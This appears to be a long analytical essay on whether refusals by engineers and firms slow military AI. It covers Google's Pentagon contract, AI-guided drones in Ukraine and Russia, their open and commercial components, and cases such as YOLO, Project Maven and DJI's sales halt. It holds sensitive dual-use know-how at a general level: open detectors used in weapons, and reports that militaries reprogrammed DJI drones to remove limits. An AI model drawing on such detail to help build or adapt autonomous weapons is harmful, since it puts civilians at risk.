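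The clause on human oversight in Google's contract may not bind the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thinks the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between identifying a target and ordering fire. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, while OpenAI kept control of its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warns that all such limits can be worked around unless Congress passes a law.

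Hassabis once tried to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and Pichai refused. By Turner's account, Hassabis then came to believe that a board probably wouldn't do the right thing "when it came to the crunch" and that trust and a seat at the table would work better. Turner replies that a person with a seat at the table faces the same crunch, with company shares and friendships at stake and less outside scrutiny. He allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but there is little sign of it, because the terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined.

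A commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* on the online forum LessWrong suggested that people inside could also sign and then quietly fail to comply. Turner replied that Google had given up any veto and promised to rework its filters, and that he could think of no senior manager who would try it. Glover's doubts about secretly working slowly in a weapons laboratory also apply, because a whole department would have to keep up the lie.

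Insiders had some effect. In March, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Project Maven. The court brief that Dean and others had signed added to their concern, according to a former official. The hesitation may have delayed the deal, though Google still signed within six weeks. The insiders' influence also depended partly on Google's earlier withdrawal from Maven.

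Google also stopped bidding for a military drone contract, which Turner takes as a sign that its ethics review can block some projects. This is the clearest case at Google of people inside changing what the company did about a weapon, but they did it by getting Google to refuse the project. That didn't make any drone safer, and another bidder could still do the work.

### Whether anyone could tell

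Good evidence that an insider had made a weapon safer would include a dated proposal from her, a record that the programme had planned something else, and tests showing fewer wrong attacks afterwards. The change would also have to stay in place after she left or a commander complained, and go beyond what the customer already required. An engineer who made a drone break off attacks outside its assigned area, for example, would only be doing what the Pentagon's directive requires of every contractor.

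None of the accounts from Google describes such a change. This is only weak evidence that insiders lack influence, because the best proof of their influence would be secret. Outsiders can't distinguish an engineer with a security clearance who prevented a disaster but can't disclose it from one who achieved nothing but believes she made a difference.

Often the company can't tell either, as Google staff pointed out in their April letter. Hassabis's test of benefits against harms is hard to apply to uses that Google cannot see. Liguori said in remarks published by IBTimes UK that management encouraged staff who raised such concerns to trust the leadership.

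The argument for staying also justifies too much, since the camp guard in Glover's essay could use it. If an engineer wins a concession, she can cite it as a reason to stay, and if she wins nothing, she can say that things would have been worse without her, so no outcome could show that she should leave.

An engineer can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would make her leave. She might list the tests she expects the firm to run within six months, show the list to a friend outside the firm, and resign if the tests aren't run. Turner similarly writes of companies that a principle is "something you commit to in advance". He adds that when people who have signed a pledge stay on after their employer crosses the line, the other side learns to ignore their next threat. Dean had left Google by August, though he has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

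### When the other side cannot refuse

Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis points out that American companies may resist defence work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese law requires firms to support the state's objectives. She leaves open whether this puts the United States at a disadvantage. Hassabis seems more worried. When Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, he co-wrote a blog post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

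Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told NPR that Russia uses the same technologies, and that machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. If Ukraine loses the war, he said, there will be "no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI".

This argument is inconsistent with Blair's, because a refusal doesn't disarm anyone if others quickly do the same work just as well. If refusing does disarm the scrupulous side, then refusers are hard enough to replace that their refusal has an effect, and critics have to argue that the effect is bad.

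The argument also depends on what the refuser withholds. An engineer who refuses to work for her own army withholds her skills only from that army, while a researcher who stops publishing detectors withholds them from every army, including the enemy's. Someone who wants to help only her own side should therefore be wary of improving public code, since the other side can download it the same day.

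The state of the war matters even more. Suppose a refusal delays a module by three months in a country evenly matched with its attacker. The attacker fields its own version on time, and the defenders fight at a disadvantage for three months. Catching up later won't bring back the people they lost. If refusal delays weapons as its supporters hope, a Ukrainian engineer has a strong reason not to refuse.

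An engineer may still be able to build software like that on Azhnyuk's drone, which takes over from the pilot only for the last 500 metres, while declining to let the machine choose the target. This limit would make the drone little less useful as long as the pilot can find a target before he loses the link. It would matter more against a swarm of incoming drones, or where jamming starts too far from the front for the pilot to find a target, and that is the case Azhnyuk has in mind.

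If the country is two years ahead of its rival and nobody is attacking it, the same three-month delay leaves it 21 months ahead. If the rival is building mainly out of fear of the leader, the delay may slow both of them. The leader also has time to test, so the argument is much weaker. It still applies to some extent, because the leader can't be sure of its lead and public code shortens it.

A country that is far ahead also has to worry about its own government. In an interview reported by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, Amodei imagined one person commanding a million armed robots and said this would fundamentally undermine democracy, because robots, unlike soldiers, can't refuse unconstitutional orders. On this view, the freedoms that an open society's army is supposed to protect include the freedom to refuse.

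Turner grants, for the sake of argument, that democracies will lose to authoritarian states unless America adopts autonomous weapons. He still denies that a company must give the Pentagon whatever it asks for, because it could allow the uses it thinks justified and refuse the others. Officials who want AI available for all lawful uses would reply that the company shouldn't be the one to choose. But they can't settle that by pointing to Ukraine's emergency, since the AI on Azhnyuk's drones runs on a small onboard computer and, as he told NPR, is very different from the data-centre AI that powers Claude.

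## How much of an autonomous weapon can be built from open and commercial parts

Azhnyuk described his drones to NPR as "sort of calculators". Unlike the models in data centres, their AI is a small neural network that recognises a few kinds of object, plus a program that steers the drone towards one of them. The computer it runs on has to be cheap because every attack destroys it.

A firm can build such a drone without anything from a frontier AI developer, but it needs a detector, an autopilot, a chip, motors, cameras, combat footage, a warhead and people who can make them work together. Someone could in principle refuse to supply each of these, and the war in Ukraine suggests which refusals a builder could work around.

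### Drones that a person aims

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, is the most detailed account of these drones. Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and officials, along with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that Ukrainian engineers retrain existing vision models and open-source software on footage from the front. According to her interviewees, drones with automatic guidance hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way. At those rates, an army that used to send eight or nine drones at a target could send one or two.

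Interviewees in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) attributed the drones' greater effectiveness to automatic navigation, although the headline emphasizes retraining. Portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 or 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, hills and buildings block the signal, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. None of this stops a drone that has already locked on to its target from further out.

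A drone can lock on to a target without recognising it. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the software on Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, but it doesn't need to, because the operator has already chosen the target. The traffic-camera engineer's detector would therefore add much less to this drone than to one that has to find a target by itself.

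The hit rates are estimates from people on the Ukrainian side, some of whom sell the modules, and no published trial confirms them. They also depend on the pilot. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, and Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as a baseline and puts the rate with AI guidance at about 80 percent. For these crews, the module roughly doubles the hit rate. Beginners gain more, and they can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

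Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its module, a camera combined with a small computer, cost about $50 to $100. The basic Molniya drone reportedly cost about $300 at first, and $5,000 in a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link. Bondar compares the Molniya with the Lancet, which does a similar job for around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets.

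Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and an army needs 8.5 of them per hit, so each hit costs $4,250. If adding a $100 guidance module to each drone cuts the number needed to 1.5, a hit costs $900. Even if refusals made the module ten times as expensive, a hit would cost only $2,250. The army would save money until the module cost about $2,300, so refusals would have to raise its price about 23 times before the army stopped buying it. Refusing workers leave the fewest jobs empty when demand responds this weakly to price.

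The number of these drones in use is harder to establish. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. Another type, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and its pilots say the number has since multiplied, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. According to the same report, drones under full human control are still very numerous and cause most of the casualties. Bondar writes that every Russian Molniya drone now in mass production has basic AI guidance.

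In most of these systems, a person still picks the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in an interview that many Ukrainian drones now lock on to a target their operator has marked. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg relayed the interview in *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Under the American directive, these weapons are semi-autonomous.

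### Drones that choose for themselves

In 2025 CSIS concluded that Ukraine's drones were not yet fully autonomous. A year later Bondar judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which has been in combat use since February 2025. It searches for targets with its own cameras and finds its way without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukrainian specialists who examined drones shot down in June and July 2025 found mobile-phone modems in them, so an operator could still have had a connection. Drones recovered that October and November had no modem or other communication equipment.

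In the best-known V2U incident, in May 2025, seven drones reportedly detected a cluster of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones chose targets as a group. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and that software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Unlike an earlier generation of AI-guided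 drones, those Russia tested over the city between May and July did not need a pilot to confirm the target, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian account of the same investigation.

Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how much its operators decided. If they chose that particular station's tanks, the American directive might class the drone as semi-autonomous, but if they chose only a neighbourhood, the software selected the target. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the operators sent the drone to the general area and it found its own target there.

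Ukraine has built such weapons too. In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. The article adds that Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there, but that the technology has not spread widely. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had also tested an autonomous system in 2026 against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

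### The detector

Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object detector. Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO family of detectors, had already quit computer vision research when YOLOv5 was released. Refusing to work on detectors does almost nothing to slow this part of the weapon, since the published version evidently works well enough for Russia to keep using it.

Commercial software is almost as easy to find. The American drone maker Skydio wrote its tracking software to follow athletes and later adapted it for reconnaissance in Ukraine. The Russian firm ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells civilian drones with software that detects faults in energy installations and the edges of fires and floods. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that an AI feature he called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to ZALA's civilian software, IRRA, and infers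 that the two share an architecture. If so, engineers who improved IRRA for inspecting energy installations may have helped the Lancet without taking a weapons job.

Armies can also get detectors by capturing them. The modules Ukrainian investigators recovered from the Russian drones were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the list of objects the software was trained to attack. Ukrainian firms encrypt their modules because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy a protected program. An engineer who works only for her own side relies on that encryption to keep the enemy from using her work.

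### ArduPilot

ArduPilot, a free autopilot, keeps an aircraft stable, flies it between waypoints and reports its position to the ground. Hobbyists began it in the late 2000s through DIY Drones, an online community founded by Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*. Volunteers still develop it, and people use it for surveying, research and rescue work.

ArduPilot's code of conduct commits its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate turning vehicles that run the software into weapons. A contributor should therefore not answer a forum question about arming a drone. The code of conduct does not bind users, however, because ArduPilot's open-source licence lets anyone run, change and share the software for any purpose.

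On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with drones smuggled close to them in trucks. Ukraine said that the drones hit 41 aircraft. Anderson recognised ArduPilot in the footage and said publicly that it had started in his basement. Dnes.bg reported that, according to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along their planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when the drones detected their targets. The drones may therefore have combined a free autopilot with automatic terminal guidance, though Ukraine's planners had chosen the airfields and the aircraft.

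The developers' rule made no difference to the airfield attack, because Ukraine didn't need their help and they could not have withdrawn the code even if they had known about the attack. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, describes drones that are more autonomous than those used in it. The company told CSIS that its drones can receive a mission through ArduPilot to find and destroy targets inside a given zone, and carry it out with no radio link. A drone on such a mission would be an autonomous weapon, because the operator picks only the zone. The contributors can still truthfully say that they helped nobody arm a drone, and Williams would give that some weight.

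A company that keeps control of its software has somewhat more power over users. The Chinese firm DJI, which makes the small camera drones that both armies have flown throughout the war, can send out updates and build in height limits. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how both sides reprogrammed the drones to remove such limits. By one account, they modified DJI's software 40 times in two years. DJI also halted sales in both countries, but this did not stop the supply. The armies had to work repeatedly to get around DJI's restrictions, whereas ArduPilot's rule required no such work.

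### The chip

The American chip company Nvidia makes the Jetson Orin, the computer in the V2U and in the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia. Jetson modules are ordinary commercial products that start at $249 and are sold to students, developers and start-ups. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that they are not available in Russia or designed for military purposes, and that it can't track them after sale. It also said it would act if it found a customer breaking American export controls. Those controls cover the large chips used in data centres, but not modules like the Jetson.

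Nvidia had already declined to sell to Russia, but Russia got the modules anyway, through resellers or by another route. Ukrainian investigators have now linked the modules to four Russian weapon families. To make its refusal effective, a firm would have to check who its distributors sell to, and who those customers sell to, for a product it sells in large numbers.

Bondar used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of electronics recovered from Russian weapons to identify the makers of 705 drone processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI. American companies had made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies had made under 9 percent of the total. She classified the parts by the location of the maker's headquarters, which may not be where the factory is, and included any processor that could in theory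 run AI. The count doesn't show which parts Russia would struggle to replace.

Russia could probably make do with weaker processors. The Fourth Law says it has object recognition running on very inexpensive hardware, and a weaker processor can run many of the same programs more slowly. The delay matters more for a drone diving at a moving lorry than for one flying towards a fuel tank. If Nvidia stopped every diversion of its processors, Russia would lose some speed and accuracy and have to rewrite some software, but it would probably keep its simplest lock-on drones.

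### Motors, batteries and cameras

Bondar's count covers only electronics that could support AI. According to Tollast, China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components. It also dominates production of the permanent magnets in their motors and has restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal cameras. A refusal to supply these parts is the hardest to get around.

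The refusals here come from a government and have nothing to do with conscience. China held back batteries from Skydio in December 2024, and it has tightened Ukraine's access to magnets while more components flow to Russia. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Tollast about an attempt in late 2022 to buy Chinese drones through a third country. Somebody intercepted the shipment, and the Ukrainians lost a bidding war with the Russians.

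Substitutes for Chinese parts exist, but some cost up to ten times as much. The US Army's 2026 budget lists packs of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Many of the drones flying in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each. American production is also limited. Three leading manufacturers together made about 48,000 small drones a year as of July 2025, while Ukraine hoped to buy 4.5 million that year. Manufacturers may therefore offer a replacement for Chinese motors long before they can deliver a million of them.

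China's restrictions raise prices, cause delays and push customers to build their own factories, as a successful refusal to work on autonomous weapons would. But they affect all drones, including those that drop medicine or survey crops, and hit one side of the war much harder than the other. They also give buyers a reason to depend less on China. Ukraine's forces already got 96 percent of the drones they used in 2024 from domestic makers, though many of those makers still need Chinese parts.

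A Chinese worker or factory owner who objected to the war in Ukraine could not easily withhold parts from it the way the state can. The same motor works equally well in a crop sprayer and a bomber drone, and Ukrainian bomber drones grew out of agricultural designs. A supplier who didn't want to arm anyone would have to turn away farmers too, or trust what buyers said about how they would use the motors.

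Unlike the open and commercial parts, warheads come from manufacturers who already know they work on weapons. An army at war gets munitions from its own arsenals and allies, so an engineer at a software firm has no influence over this part of the weapon.

### Combat footage

In 2022, a group of Ukrainian volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team began labelling Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads and training models to recognise them. The models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along highways. The team had to start again with drone footage, which showed the same vehicles from above, at different sizes and often in poor resolution.

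Their experience is the clearest evidence that a road-camera detector is only a starting point for weapons work. Volunteers and private companies helped label the new footage under common rules covering things such as season and image quality. The team tested on separate pictures, including tanks hidden in bushes or under netting, and found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, did better than a single large one. Vetted manufacturers can train on selected parts of the collection inside the ministry's system, without removing the pictures.

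The work continues because defenders change how targets look. In Zaporizhzhia, they have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

The ministry could refuse access to its footage, and the people who label it could refuse to do so. A researcher who publishes detectors can't withhold the footage, because she never had it. Ukrainians defending their country seem unlikely to refuse, though a worker labelling pictures for a foreign contractor may. The footage is also getting easier to buy. By June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, an American company that prepares data for the US military, had added more than 500,000 hours of labelled combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for defence contractors to use. Some developers manage with less. ZIR trained its software on open data, and told CSIS that the software can identify infantry, civilian cars, lorries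 and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away.

### Making the parts work together

ZIR sells a module about the size of a bar of soap for fitting to other companies' drones. Fitting it to a new model still takes several weeks to a month. That is much less than the five months in the invented case, but ZIR had already built the module and knew where it would fail.

Money and engineers don't guarantee success. Skydio built its X2 drone to American military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor worry, and the drone did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that could cope with conditions there. Since 2021, Kronshtadt, a Russian company that depends on state contracts, has promoted drones that fly and fight as a coordinated group. Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded any,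 and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Volunteers and civilian engineers developed the Molniya in garage workshops, in close touch with soldiers. The Russian state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective. These engineers had quick information about what went wrong at the front, which Kronshtadt apparently lacked. Refusal could withhold this information, since nobody can download it, but the people who have it are often volunteers who want to help their army win. The same is true in Ukraine, where CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes engineers working in repair vans and workshops near the front. Executives told CSIS that Russian forces, which once took a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology, may now need only two or three days.

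Making a weapon reliable without a human is harder still. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own. An error along the way could turn it against friendly troops or civilians, with no operator to notice. The drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear a building, and a better propane tank detector would not have saved the people below. Finding such faults takes many flights over many kinds of ground, and somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

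An army can also skip that step. Bondar writes that Russia kept developing the V2U after the drone had caused civilian casualties. A military that insists on low error rates needs engineers who know how to achieve them, so their refusal could delay an autonomous weapon for a long time. But a military that accepts the errors can field a less accurate weapon without those engineers, and its mistakes will harm some civilians.

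### Who could withhold the scarce parts

An engineer would have more effect by withholding her own work on data, integration or testing than by withdrawing a published detector. But the people with the most control over the scarce parts are officials in Beijing, defence ministries with footage, and engineers who work alongside soldiers, and few of them want to stop.

Her position is stronger in a country at peace. CSIS advises armies without their own battlefield data to plan well ahead, since they have to collect and label examples of enemy equipment before they can train or check a detector. These armies also have no front where they can learn from a failed attack by the next morning. A few experienced people there may be doing work that dozens of teams do in Ukraine, and if they refuse, the army has fewer alternatives. It can still buy a finished module from a Ukrainian firm, if Kyiv allows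 the export, or labelled footage from Enabled Intelligence.

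## What happened after researchers and firms refused

An army that wants a detector, an autopilot or a camera drone can usually get one from someone. Since 2018 several researchers and firms have declined to help, publicly or privately. Enough is known about five of these refusals to examine who took over, how soon, how the replacement differed, and whether anyone else refused.

### YOLO after Joseph Redmon

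Redmon created YOLO as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The detector finds all the objects in an image in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video. His doubts were already visible in the 2018 paper on the third version, which he wrote with his supervisor, Ali Farhadi. The paper ends with sarcastic remarks about the funders of such research, including the military, and a footnote acknowledges funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effect on privacy.

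Redmon had put his code in the public domain, so he could withhold only his future work. Alexey Bochkovskiy, a programmer who had maintained his own improved copy of the code for years, published YOLOv4 on 23 April 2020 with Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao of Academia Sinica in Taiwan. They reported that it scored about ten points higher than Redmon's last version on the standard accuracy scale and ran 12 percent faster. The American company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June.

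Redmon released his three versions of YOLO in June 2015, December 2016 and April 2018, at intervals of 18 and 16 months. At that pace, a fourth would have appeared between August and October 2019, so Bochkovskiy's YOLOv4, released in April 2020, was six to eight months late. The two months between Redmon's tweet and YOLOv4 are a poor measure of the delay, because Redmon had already stopped when he announced his decision and Bochkovskiy had started long before. In the meantime, users who needed something better could turn to other detectors, such as Google's EfficientDet, published in November 2019.

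Even the longer delay would not have affected Russia's V2U drone, because the YOLOv5 detector it reportedly runs was more than four years old when the drone entered combat. Other teams have since released several more versions of YOLO, so detector researchers as a group did not stop as Redmon did. But he had said he was troubled by the effects of his own work, and YOLOv4's success doesn't show that he was wrong to stop contributing.

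### Project Maven after Google

In 2018, Google staff petitioned against a contract under which the company's software labelled objects in drone video so that analysts could find what mattered more quickly. The software did not select targets or order strikes. Managers played down the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept revealed that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. More than 700 academics also signed a letter asking Google to end the contract, and on 1 June 2018 executives announced that they would let it expire in March 2019.

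More than a dozen large defence firms then approached Pentagon officials and offered to take over, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The following year Google's Kent Walker told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would do the work, partly on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google would therefore still supply some of the computing after withdrawing its AI. The Intercept, which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. In December, AI News (2019) relayed a Business Insider report that the vendor was Palantir, an American data-analysis company with many military customers.

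Nobody in government seems to have published an estimate of how much time the Pentagon lost. Google gave nine months' notice and kept working, so the work may not have been interrupted at all. Current and former officials had feared "disastrous effects", Tadjdeh wrote in *Google Versus The Pentagon*. Chris Lynch, who recruited technologists for the Pentagon, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department would go ahead with less capable people if it had to, and that their mistakes might endanger soldiers. General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, sounded calmer in November 2019. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, he praises the products Google delivered and seems relieved that the quarrel came in peacetime rather than during a crisis.

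The programme has since grown much larger. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that Palantir won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and manage targets, to thousands of users at five of the American military's combatant commands. By April 2026 all the combatant commands used it, as did the forces fighting Iran, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project. She said in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that American forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of that war. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* puts Palantir's Maven work at $13 billion, without explaining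 the figure, compared with about $70 million for the whole project in 2017.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business during the protest, blames the refusal for part of what followed. SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* quotes her as writing that the contractors who took over from Google added offensive targeting, which Google's contract had explicitly excluded. If she is right, the staff who forced Google out made the outcome worse by their own standards.

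Greene's argument assumes that the Pentagon would have kept the exclusion had Google stayed, which seems doubtful. Manson describes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, as determined to get AI past the intelligence analysts and to the people running operations. Cukor could have pressed Google to drop the exclusion, or given the targeting work to another firm and kept Google on image recognition. Google's staying might have slowed him down a little. Greene also led the business that lost the contract and is defending her own decision to take it.

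The protest had one documented effect on autonomous weapons, which was unrelated to who wrote the software. Pentagon leaders had been discussing whether to tell the military's weapons engineers explicitly that the directive on autonomy did not ban autonomous weapons. The Center for Public Integrity found that the quarrel with Google halted this discussion, at least for a time, while the department sought support from an advisory board of technology executives. An internal memo of 28 June 2018 warned that the Pentagon had entered a contest over "the strategic narrative" unprepared. The department also gave its new AI centre humanitarian projects to start with, such as disaster response. How long the halt lasted is unclear, but the Pentagon had issued a revised directive by January 2023.

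Google's large competitors did not withdraw as Google had. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in a blog post that withdrawing would reduce the company's chance to influence how the technology was used. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's summary of Manson's book, Maven used algorithms from Amazon and Microsoft in wars. Around the same time, Google dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, reportedly for ethical reasons, so its staff may have influenced that decision too.

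### KAIST and Hanwha

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened an AI laboratory with Hanwha Systems, part of an arms group that also made cluster munitions at the time. The laboratory planned to work on command software, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training systems, and object recognition and tracking.

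On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from around 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity, including on weapons without such control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April.

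This is the quickest success of the five, and how the researchers organised it helps explain why. They signed together, so nobody had to go first. They threatened to withhold something every KAIST department needed, while the laboratory was a small part of the university. The boycott would end as soon as Shin made the promise, so he had a reason to make it.

It's less clear that KAIST gave anything up. Shin said the university had never planned to build such weapons, and if that is true, the boycott only got it to state its existing policy publicly. The laboratory stayed open and could continue its work on recognising and tracking objects, which a drone needs to pick its own targets. The promise came with no inspections, and outsiders have no way to check how the work was used.

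Hanwha itself made no promise, and in December 2023 American forces tested its Arion-SMET, an unmanned vehicle that can carry supplies or wounded soldiers. It can also mount a gun and turn it towards the sound of shots. At a Seoul arms fair in October 2025, Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the group, showed a guided weapon that is launched from a rocket system, circles over an area, and uses AI to look for targets. Hanwha has its own engineers and other partners, so these products aren't evidence that KAIST broke its promise. They do show that a university's promise does little to restrict an arms maker that can hire elsewhere.

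### DJI's sales halt

DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine on 26 April 2022, saying it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. It had other reasons to be careful, since the Ukrainian government had publicly accused it the month before of helping Russia and demanded that it stop doing business there.

By then Ukrainian forces had already used thousands of DJI's Mavic drones in the defence of Kyiv, according to a Ukrainian charity cited by Tollast. Only a small part of the supply came through government orders. One purchase announced in March 2022 covered 2,372 drones, while civilian and military networks bought many others. DJI's halt did not stop these buyers from using shops and dealers in other countries. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that, according to customs data, more than $12 million in Chinese drones and parts, including DJI products, had entered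 Russia in the year after the invasion, often through small exporters.

DJI's drones can be a small share of those at the front and still fly a large share of the reconnaissance missions. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that his country was buying 60 percent of the world's output of DJI's Mavics. But if domestic makers supplied 96 percent of the drones that Ukraine's forces used in 2024, DJI and all other foreign brands together supplied at most 4 percent. Both figures can be right, because most drones at the front are cheap attack models that fly once, while a Mavic used for reconnaissance comes back and flies again.

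Price helps explain why buyers went to so much trouble. In 2022 a Mavic with a thermal camera cost about $5,000. The American Teal Golden Eagle, with a thermal sensor of the same resolution and stronger encryption, cost $14,800. Dealers could therefore have resold the Mavic for nearly three times DJI's price and still undercut the American drone. Ukraine received 15 Golden Eagles in April 2022 and about 200 a year later.

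The drones that replaced DJI's official supply were thus mostly DJI's own. The sales halt ended official supply and support, but the drones kept their built-in features, including a signal that put pilots in danger. DJI's AeroScope receiver, designed to help the authorities identify drones, also used this signal to show where the pilot was standing, so Russian forces could use it to find Ukrainian crews. DJI said nobody could switch the signal off, but both sides eventually did so by changing the drones' software. By the summer of 2022, they were also programming DJI drones to fly along set waypoints when jamming cut the radio link.

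The following year, the Chinese government went further than DJI and banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes. There is no sign that DJI's decision prompted the ban. Such a ban is hard to enforce, as DJI's decision was, because a drone sold to a surveyor in Warsaw can be at the front a few days later.

### Google and the drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon opened a contest on 13 January 2026 for software that lets one person command many different drones by voice. A commander might say "left", and the software would turn this into instructions for each drone. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), up to $100 million is available over increasingly difficult rounds. Companies that fail a round drop out, and those that succeed move on to further contracts. Such software does not have to choose targets,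 but the plans for later rounds include "target-related awareness and sharing".

Google's proposal for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was among those that succeeded, but the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of a Bloomberg report, says that Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", while internal records mentioned an ethics review. Some of the staff who worked on the entry were disappointed. Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon about ten weeks later, so it was willing to sell general-purpose models for secret military work but not to build a system for commanding swarms.

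OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI stayed in the Pentagon's contest after Google left. The rules allowed the Pentagon to select companies only before the first round, so no newcomer could replace Google later, but the contest had enough entrants without a replacement.

The firms that stayed had accepted very different roles. OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were expected to work on the entire project, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). If Google's exit improved SpaceX's chances, the Pentagon may end up with a supplier that sets fewer limits. This is a guess, because what Google had offered to build is not public.

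Anthropic had also applied, during its dispute with the Pentagon, and was not selected. It judged that its proposal stayed within the company's limits and would help develop and test the technology. This is consistent with Amodei's view that autonomous weapons are not yet reliable enough.

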